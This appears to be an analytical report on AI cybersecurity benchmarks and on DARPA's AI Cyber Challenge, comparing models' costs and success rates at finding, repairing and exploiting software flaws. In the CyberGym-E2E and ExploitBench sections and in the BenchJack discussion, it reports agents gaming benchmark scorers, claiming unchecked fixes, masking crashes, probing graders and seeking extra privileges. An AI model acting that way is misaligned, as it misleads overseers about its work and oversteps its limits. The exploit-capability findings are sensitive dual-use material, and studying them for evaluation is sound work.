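Models with similar scores can also differ in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are only 1.3 points apart on CyberGym, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concluded that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI attributes some of the confusion about which model was better to benchmarks on which both already scored close to the maximum.

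Developers have begun to give more prominence to tests other than CyberGym. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a later model, lists five cybersecurity benchmarks but not CyberGym. Anthropic likewise highlights four other tests when summarising the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Does a high score predict real discoveries?

Wang and colleagues tested this by having agents search for unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and received only the code, as at Level 0. The researchers then examined every crash by hand to find its cause and remove duplicates.

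| Model | CyberGym score | Crashes in current software | Confirmed zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 9.4% (full set) | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% (300 tasks) | 56 | 22 |

Together, the two models found 25 distinct flaws, four of which both models found. Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for what agents can do in the real world, because the model with the higher CyberGym score also found more new flaws.

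Two models are too few to show that benchmark scores predict new discoveries. If scores and discoveries were unrelated, the model with the higher score would still find more flaws about half the time. The test also used the same scaffold, kind of project and method of detecting flaws as the benchmark, so it suggests only that skill at reproducing old memory faults carries over to finding new ones in similar code. It is not evidence about logic flaws in web applications, which don't cause a crash.

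Even if the ranking holds, a score doesn't indicate how many flaws a model will find in a search. GPT-5 reproduced more than a fifth of the known flaws in the benchmark but found only about one new flaw for every 20 projects. Most current releases may have had no flaw that it could find. The researchers spent more than $40,000 on model fees across all their experiments but don't report the cost of this search separately, so its cost per flaw is unknown.

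Agents also found new flaws while attempting the standard tasks, which is a better argument for the benchmark's relevance. Their inputs crashed the supposedly fixed version of a program 759 times, and the scoring rule counted these attempts as failures. Wang and colleagues reran the inputs on the latest releases. Thirty-five still caused crashes, which they traced to nine previously unknown flaws. These flaws had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. Including the 25 flaws from the open search, agents found 34 zero-days, and maintainers had fixed 10 of them when the paper appeared.

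GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 shared only four of 25 findings, although they come from one company and worked in the same scaffold. This is relevant to Vlcek's argument that people who use the same public models will all find the same flaws. At least with these early agents, a second searcher could still find something new.

### Finding and fixing a flaw without a hint

Two benchmarks from 2026 withhold the description and require a repair as well. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, used 920 past flaws from 139 projects, again from OSS-Fuzz. The agent receives the old code and the tools to build it. It passes if it completes three steps in order:

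1. It produces an input that crashes the program.
2. It changes the code so that the same input no longer causes a crash.
3. The project's own tests still pass after the change.

A fourth check runs the historical input that first exposed the known flaw. If the repaired program still crashes, the agent has fixed a different flaw, which counts as a success too. The researchers also ran an easier version in which the agent receives the crashing input and the crash report and only has to repair the flaw.

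The table shows results for three models from early 2026, each limited to $10 and 90 minutes per task. It also shows results for one of them without the spending limit.

| Model | Found a flaw | Found and fixed a flaw | Also fixed the known flaw | Repair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
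| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

Finding a flaw was the main obstacle. Once an agent had found one, it nearly always produced a repair that passed. Part of the difference between models came from their prices. Opus 4.6 cost more per token, and without the spending limit its score came close to GPT-5.4's.

With spending limited to $10 per task, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of tasks, so each flaw it found and fixed cost at most about $15 in model fees, including failed attempts. If only the known flaw in each task counts, the maximum is $45. The $15 figure is the right one for someone who wants any real flaw. But it comes from old code, which still contains flaws that developers have since removed, so GPT-5.4 would probably find fewer flaws in a current release for the same money.

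Additional flaws also became more expensive to find as the budget rose, so a low average cost per flaw doesn't mean the next one will be as cheap. Shi and colleagues measured how the success rate changed with the budget on an earlier set of 615 tasks. Raising Gemini 3 Pro's limit from $1 to $2 per task increased its success rate from 4.7% to 11.9%, at a cost of at most $14 per additional success. Raising it from $5 to $10 increased the rate from 17.4% to 22.6%, with the additional successes costing at most $96 each.

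The researchers also read 200 records of Claude Opus 4.5 at work. Failed agents had often found the right part of the code but could not work out how an input would reach it. Some reached their text limit or gave up after a few guesses. Some claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking. A small fraction of the repairs that passed only blocked the crash where the sanitizer reported it and left the underlying mistake in place. The researchers recommend that people review such repairs before using them, which would add to the cost per accepted fix.

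Both CyberGym sets consist of memory faults in C and C++. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), from the company Collinear AI, covers a wider range. Its 250 tasks include 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages, among them faults in access control, cryptography and password handling. The researchers inserted new flaws into real open-source projects. The agent is told what the system does and what kinds of attack its owners worry about, but not which flaw to look for, where it is or how many places need repair. It has an hour to inspect and repair the code. An attempt passes if the prepared attacks fail and the program still works.

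Claude Opus 5.5 did best in November 2026, passing on 67.1% of attempts. It passed 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Prices varied far more than success rates, as the results for three of the eleven models show.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success in four attempts | Average cost per attempt | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
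| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |

The last column shows the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly 90 times as much per success as DeepSeek's model, though its success rate was only 6.6 points higher. Over four attempts, DeepSeek's model solved slightly more tasks. For routine checks of large amounts of code, a buyer might reasonably start with the cheaper model and use an expensive one where it fails.

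To do that, the buyer needs to know when the model has failed. Failures are clear at once in CWE-bench because its developers wrote the attacks and tests in advance. A real project has no prepared attack for an unknown flaw, so somebody has to check the agent's work. At Pesoli and colleagues' assumed validation rates, even half an hour of checking costs $50 to $125, hundreds of times the seven cents above. The benchmark price is a good estimate of C_G, the cost of generating candidates, but omits most of the other costs.

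Every task in CWE-bench and the two CyberGym sets also contains at least one flaw, so success rates leave out the cost of searching code that has none and of rejecting the resulting false reports. For this reason, depthfirst wants benchmarks to report the number of false positives per confirmed flaw.

Success rates for repair also vary widely with the test. The security company Endor Labs asked Claude Fable 5 to fix vulnerabilities without changing what the software did. The model's code worked in 59.8% of cases but was secure in only 19.0%. By contrast, success rates were over 80% in the repair-only version of CyberGym-E2E, where the agent starts with a crash report that points to the fault.

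### What agents spend the money on

In October 2026, Lu and Chen's *Where Do the Tokens Go?* traced the cost of individual runs on ten CyberGym tasks. The agents got no description of the flaw, but they were told where the program takes in data and given some guidance on the input format, which makes the task easier than a fully open search. The study counts any input that crashes the old version of the program as a success. It separately records whether the fixed version survives the same input, as it should if the agent has found the known flaw.

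They compared four agents. Three ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the differences between those three come mainly from the scaffold. One of the scaffolds was originally part of Cybench and shares its name.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a crash | Tasks with the known flaw | Billed cost, ten tasks | Cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
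| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 5 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

With the same model, the cost per success varied by a factor of more than eleven. Lu and Chen suggest that EnIGMA and Cybench's agent may lose information and have to find it again, because they cut off old parts of their working record when it grows too long, but the experiment could not isolate this cause. They also ran each combination only once on each of ten tasks, so a single lucky or unlucky run changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

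They then repeated the tests with four existing methods for reducing costs, for a total of 200 runs. The runs used 777 million tokens, an average of nearly four million each. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and working out what might be wrong and what would trigger it took another 17.3%.

The same two activities caused most of the failures, but ranked in the opposite order. Lu and Chen examined the 67 unsuccessful runs, weighted them equally, and split the blame for each one evenly among the causes they could document. Working out the flaw and its trigger accounted for 40% of the blame, understanding the code for 28%, and problems with the software environment for 16%. Writing the input, once the agent knew what was needed, was a minor cause. In 38 of the runs, there was no sign that the agent had ever tested an input on the program.

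None of the four cost-saving methods worked consistently. The agent succeeded both with and without the method, and spent less with it, in only 39 of 160 comparisons. Some methods cost more to run than they saved, and others supplied information that did not help with the flaw. Lu and Chen's own tool, which records what the agent has already established about the code, lowered total costs on 20 tasks by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without reducing success. These savings are useful but small compared with the differences between scaffolds.

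### Can a model score well without the skill?

An agent can get a high score by cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by another team from Berkeley, describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score well without doing the work. The team applied it to ten popular benchmarks for agents and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, BenchJack achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task. Typically, the agent could alter the environment in which the scoring took place, or the scoring program trusted results that the agent could change. Models have also cheated in practice. The paper cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which two models gamed more than 30% of their runs.

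None of the ten benchmarks tests bug finding, and CyberGym's basic scoring rule is harder to cheat. An agent submits an input, and the benchmark runs it on two copies of the program, so a false claim of success gets no credit. CyberGym-E2E may be easier to cheat because the agent works in the same environment that builds and tests the software. Shi and colleagues therefore prevented agents from editing the tests and the scripts that run them. CWE-bench cuts agents off from the internet so that they can't look up a published fix, and its checks reject the fix for the original flaw in each project. The audit also found that, on four benchmarks with sound basic designs, up to three rounds of corrections reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat from nearly 100% to under 10%.

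Memorization is harder to rule out, because the flaws in CyberGym and their fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. If memorization helped, models should do worse on the later flaws. Shi and colleagues did the same for CyberGym-E2E.

| Model and benchmark | Earlier flaws | Later flaws |
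|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini, CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CyberGym-E2E, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2, CyberGym-E2E, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memory had little effect. That looks right for the Claude models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 succeeded about 40% less often on the later flaws. The CyberGym comparisons had only 88 to 142 later flaws per model, too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance when success rates are so low. The tests rule out memory as the main source of these scores, but it could still have contributed moderately.

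Comparing scores on flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff can't test for memorisation in newer models, because the original CyberGym set has no flaws recent enough. Its latest flaw dates from April 2025, and the training data of Claude Opus 4.5 extends to May 2025. Wang and colleagues had also argued that persistently low scores were evidence against memorisation, but that argument stopped applying once scores passed 80%.

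Testing models on newly created flaws is one way around this problem. CWE-bench has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the private ones. The inserted flaws in both sets were new to the models, so the similar scores mostly show that the sets are about equally difficult. The private tasks will be more useful as a check once later models could have trained on the public ones. Microsoft also tested MDASH on a private program with 21 planted flaws. It reports that MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms, which is a good result, though the test was small.

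ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because of concerns that exposure to old flaws had affected benchmark results, OpenAI tested its models on a new version built from real flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the new one, while its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so exposure to the old ones may not explain the whole drop.

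## How well can AI turn bugs into working attacks in tests?

In CyberGym, an agent succeeds when its input crashes a program. An attacker usually needs more than a crash, and many flaws can only cause a crash. Turning a flaw into an exploit is a separate skill from finding it. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic says this gap is deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

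Exploit tests also help estimate π_e, the share of genuine vulnerabilities that are exploitable, which Pesoli and colleagues need to calculate the cost per exploitable flaw. People who only read the code can easily misjudge whether a flaw is exploitable. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that a standard defence should have made useless to an attacker. The defence did not cover the faulty code, and the researchers noticed this only because Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit.

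Some tests grade attempts by how much control the agent gains over the program. The lowest grades are for a crash, and the middle grades are for partial control, such as the ability to change memory that should be out of reach. The top grade is for full control, which means the agent can make the program run instructions it chooses. Defences make each step harder, so a score means little unless readers know which defences were on.

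### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's first widely quoted exploit test used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. The model produced two crude but working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in fees. It attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs websites' code. The test left out Firefox's process sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and other outer defences, so either exploit would have needed further flaws to get out of a real browser.

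Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a version of the test with 250 attempts, five for each of 50 categories of crash. If Mythos Preview also had 250 attempts, it succeeded in about 72% of them. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98%, so the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

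The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, which may have exploited far fewer distinct flaws. Part of the task is to choose a promising crash from those available, so a few easily exploitable flaws could account for many of the successes. The result shows a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but it isn't enough to calculate π_e for Firefox.

A second test by Anthropic requires the model to find a flaw as well as exploit it. It gets an entry point into an open-source program and no hint about what might be wrong. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases, the second tier in about 100, and the third tier once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers and a handful in the next two, and reached the top tier, full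 control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

That is one full success per 700 entry points, and about one per 60 lesser crashes. Carlini and colleagues describe the ten targets as fully patched, meaning they had all the available fixes. Fully patched software can still lack defences against exploitation, and the published summary of the test lists none.

By September 2026, Anthropic was using a smaller set of about 830 entry points, all with inputs known to cause a crash. The results illustrate the gap between finding bugs and turning them into working attacks.

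| Model | Attempts that found a memory flaw | Targets with the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models are equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control four times as often as Opus 5, though still on only about 2% of the entry points.

Anthropic has also tested how well models exploit smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. With up to eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took a total of $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The dollar totals depend heavily on which contracts a model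 exploits, so they can exaggerate or hide differences in skill.

Several of these tests start from a known flaw, as an attacker does when a fix is public but many users haven't installed it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time before users install the fix the patch gap. They argue that such flaws can be more dangerous than zero-days because the fix shows where the bug is. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the team found that Mythos Preview took hours to do work that used to take weeks. The human exploit developers in Ablon and Bogart's records took a median of 22 days.

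### ExploitBench

Most earlier benchmarks score each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so they don't show how far a failed attempt got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 separate achievements, called flags, in five tiers. Tier 1 is the highest, the reverse of Anthropic's numbering.

The test uses 41 past flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix. It can take up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. V8's usual defences are on, including an internal sandbox that confines the memory used by a web page's code. However, V8 runs outside the browser, so the agent doesn't face the browser's outer defences. Cheng and colleagues compare a top result to taking over a single browser tab.

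A program, not an AI judge, grades the attempts. It reruns each submission three times with a different memory layout each time and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Lee and Brumley then checked the records for cheating with another program and read some of the transcripts themselves. They found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address. None earned credit, because the addresses changed between runs. Agents also tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges on the test machine, but failed.

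The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Partial control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Full control | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $203.93 | $51.40 | $29.56 |

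Reaching the faulty code required little skill, since the fix showed where it was. Most models stopped at V8's sandbox or earlier, often with turns left. Lee and Brumley therefore think the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, and that a larger budget would not have helped them much.

Three runs on each of 41 flaws with Mythos Preview cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. By Ablon and Bogart's figures, the labour to develop an exploit costs about $12,700, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in this set. The model's cost per exploited flaw was about a ninth of that labour cost, but its exploits only had to work on one known version of V8 in a test, while Ablon and Bogart's developers produced exploits ready for use. Lee and Brumley exclude the work of making an exploit reliable on other machines and useful to an attacker,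 and warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

The scaffold affected cost more than it affected skill. GPT-5.5 cost about $6,300 in the standard scaffold and never gained full control. In OpenAI's Codex, it cost about $10 per run, or $1,230 in total, and gained full control on one flaw. That total is close to Mythos Preview's cost per exploited flaw, although one success is too few to estimate a rate.

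By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 flags, or 74%. It gained full control in 222 of 410 runs, half of which included prompts to continue if the model stopped early. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, which would require full control on all 41 flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding vulnerabilities.

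Both OpenAI models did much worse on the company's newer version, which has 20 flaws and measures how often a model gains full control. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop may come from losing credit for partial progress. OpenAI also blames the 300-turn limit, and reports that Sol scored 11.5% rather than 5.5% with fewer limits. Losing partial credit can't explain Astra's drop, but OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow full control.

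### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. The benchmark, a successor to CyberGym, has 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no fix. It has two hours to gain full control and retrieve a secret text, and it gets no credit for partial progress.

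By default, the tests run without standard defences such as the random placement of programs in memory, checks for overwritten memory and V8's internal sandbox. The researchers then reran the successful tasks with defences on.

Retrieving the secret proves that an agent broke in, but it may have used a different flaw from the one in the task, so an AI judge checks the transcript of each success. To test the judges, two of the researchers independently reviewed 59 transcripts and excluded one on which both were unsure. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all of the other 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits for unrelated flaws in the other two. The two judges agreed on 93.9% of 313 successes, and people settled the rest. Only the Claude judge checked the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their counts may be slightly too high.

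| Model | Retrieved the secret | Used the intended flaw | Still worked with defences on | Average cost per task | Cost per intended success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 | Unpublished | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |

The last column divides the cost of all 898 attempts by the number of successes. GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost only $22.99 on average, but as with the $50 OpenBSD run, nobody could have known in advance which attempts would succeed. Defences raised the cost per success further. GPT-5.5's original runs cost nearly $1,500 for each of the 21 exploits that still worked with defences on, not counting the reruns.

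Many of the break-ins used a flaw other than the intended one. Sometimes the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it decided that the intended one wouldn't work and searched elsewhere. The main score excludes these break-ins, although they would still serve an attacker's purpose.

The researchers had special access to models without the usual safety filters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases. The prices in the table therefore apply only to approved users and people who can get around the filters.

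More time also helped the strongest model. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept completing new exploits well after two hours. Later results often use the longer limit, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. OpenAI tested its models without a time limit and reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%. Anthropic now uses 869 of the tasks and has each model judge its own exploits, which makes its scores less independent than the original ones.

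### Why the two benchmarks give such different scores

Mythos 5.1 scores 74% on ExploitBench and 30.4% on ExploitGym, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5% and 30.3%. ExploitBench gives partial credit. A model that triggers a flaw and gains some control inside V8's sandbox gets several of the 16 flags, but it would get nothing for the same work in ExploitGym.

Scores also depend on which flaws a test includes. Those in ExploitBench are known or strongly suspected to allow full control. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws do, even with defences off. A perfect agent would therefore score about 65% on ExploitGym.

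Adjusting for these two differences removes most of the gap for Mythos 5.1. It gained full control in 54% of its ExploitBench runs. It succeeded on 30.4% of all ExploitGym tasks, which is 43–51% of the exploitable ones if the estimate of how many are exploitable also holds for the smaller set of tasks. Among the remaining differences, ExploitGym is harder because it withholds the fix and includes the Linux kernel, where success is rarer, and easier because its defences are off.

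A score of 30% on ExploitGym therefore doesn't mean that 70% of flaws are safe from the model, and a score of 74% on ExploitBench doesn't mean that it can exploit three quarters of browser flaws.

### Was Mythos Preview really ahead of GPT-5.5?

After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, some people objected that GPT-5.5 was about as good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a version saved during development, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April 2026.

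The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the April version. Its tests include capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find and carry out a long sequence of attack steps without help. The usual score is the average number of steps the agent completes.

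According to Epoch AI, the April version completed one of the two cyber ranges, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If the April version and any one other model were equally good, a result this favourable to the April version would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result is more convincing because several models failed, but it still rests on only three successes. Cyber ranges also test planning and movement through a network, so they are indirect evidence of how well a model writes exploits.

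Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because these intervals overlap, the index alone does not establish that Mythos Preview is further ahead than GPT-5.5.

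In tests of individual exploits, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed similarly on easier tasks, but Mythos Preview did much better against well-defended software. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. With defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked, compared with 21 of GPT-5.5's. In ExploitBench's standard scaffold, where defences are always on, Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none.

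Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose sharply after its release and was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free model use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if more had been spent on running them.

### Can AI combine several flaws into one attack?

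ExploitBench and ExploitGym mostly test whether an agent can exploit a single flaw, while an attack on a modern phone or browser usually needs a chain of several. All the evidence on chains comes from demonstrations by the companies that made the models. Nobody has published a success rate for a fixed set of fully defended targets.

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview found and combined two, three or four flaws in the Linux kernel. Each combination gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker must already have an account on it. The model also found memory flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but kernel defences prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

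In a related experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The researchers spent several days checking two of these exploits and ran them to confirm that they gave full control. They report that the model wrote both without human help after the first prompt. Both exploits needed a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant by default.

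People were more involved in the most impressive browser attack. In each of several browsers, Mythos Preview found flaws and combined them into an initial exploit without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make these exploits more serious. In one case, they added a sandbox escape and an exploit for an operating system flaw, so that opening a web page would give an attacker access to the system's kernel. Carlini and colleagues don't quantify the human share of this work, which may have required considerable expertise.

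Most of these flaws had no fix in April 2026, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the documents describing the flaws and exploits. Anthropic can use these later to prove that it hasn't changed the documents, but outsiders can't use them to check that an exploit works. Companies that used the model on their own software provide some support for Anthropic's claims. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that the model could combine minor bugs into a serious exploit.

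OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra built two attacks by chaining together previously unknown flaws. One broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The other gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. During the newer version of ExploitBench, Astra also chained two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI concludes that Astra can do such work on many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", but doesn't detail what the experts contributed to the first two attacks.

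An outside test suggests that such successes are still far from routine. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware with a concrete goal, such as breaking into a system, and plants no flaws for them to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest difficulty level.

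## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show about cost?

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to take in whole programs, find flaws that nobody had described to them and write the fixes, all without human help. This was closer to a real search than benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitGym, which give an agent one known flaw at a time and usually tell it roughly what to look for. Every team had the same budget, and each team's spending is public, so the contest is one of the few large searches for which both the total spending and the number of flaws to find are known.

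### How the contest worked

DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems in a semifinal in August 2024 and awarded the best seven teams $2 million each. These teams had a year to improve their systems for the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. Its authors had access to the organisers' records and include members of three finalist teams and of the company that organised the contest.

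The organisers copied real open-source projects and inserted new flaws, most of them modelled on past ones. Models could not have memorised these flaws, because nobody had published them. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges, systems had to search the whole program. In the other 32, they received a recent code change and had to find the flaws it introduced, which narrows the search considerably. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, states that systems had 12 hours for a whole program and 6 for a change. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

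Systems earned up to 2 points for a proof of concept, up to 6 for a correct patch, up to 1 for judging whether a static-analysis report was right, and up to 7 for a "bundle", which grouped submissions about the same flaw. A wrong bundle could lose as many points as a right one earned. Fast submissions earned more, and a high error rate reduced the total. Spending did not affect the score, so teams had no reason to save money, and the points for patches gave them good reason to spend on patching as well as on finding flaws. Team Atlanta, the winner, set aside about a quarter of its model budget for patching.

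### From semifinal to final

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 (at first reported as 70) |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 (25 in a later count) |

Sources give two sets of percentages for the final. In the award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, counted 70 planted flaws. By that count, teams found 77% of them (54) and patched 61% (43). An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, so the higher rates are the right ones. DARPA's article mistakenly calls the 68% a share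 of the flaws that teams identified. Teams patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those they found.

The large improvement over the semifinal came partly from bigger budgets and easier conditions. lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls in the blog post *Two-year Recap* that semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller and that each challenge lasted four hours. The semifinal also included the Linux kernel, which the final left out. The final used projects in the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so teams had less trouble building the software. In the semifinal, lkmidas's team had scored nothing on one or two challenges because its system failed to build the software.

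The cost per flaw may have risen between the semifinal and the final. If the semifinal budget was 200 times smaller than the final's $135,000, each system had $675. Forty systems would have spent at most $27,000, or about $1,200 for each of the 22 flaws. The equivalent figure in the final was several times higher. This estimate depends on one participant's memory and compares different sets of flaws, but a rise would fit the results of CyberGym-E2E, where each additional success cost more as budgets rose.

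The systems in the final also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Most of the 15 flaws in Java programs made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker can usually use such a flaw to crash a program but not to take control of it.

### What does $152 buy?

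DARPA's article reports that teams spent about $152 per "competition task" and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is not fair, because a task is not the same as a flaw. On the slides, Carney defined the $152 as the cost per "task success" and counted a proof of concept, a patch, a judgement on a static-analysis report and a bundle as one success each, so a system could earn all four from a single flaw. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, also gave the figure as $152 "per successful task" in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025).

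It is also unclear how DARPA arrived at $152. The slides give total spending of $359,000, which would imply

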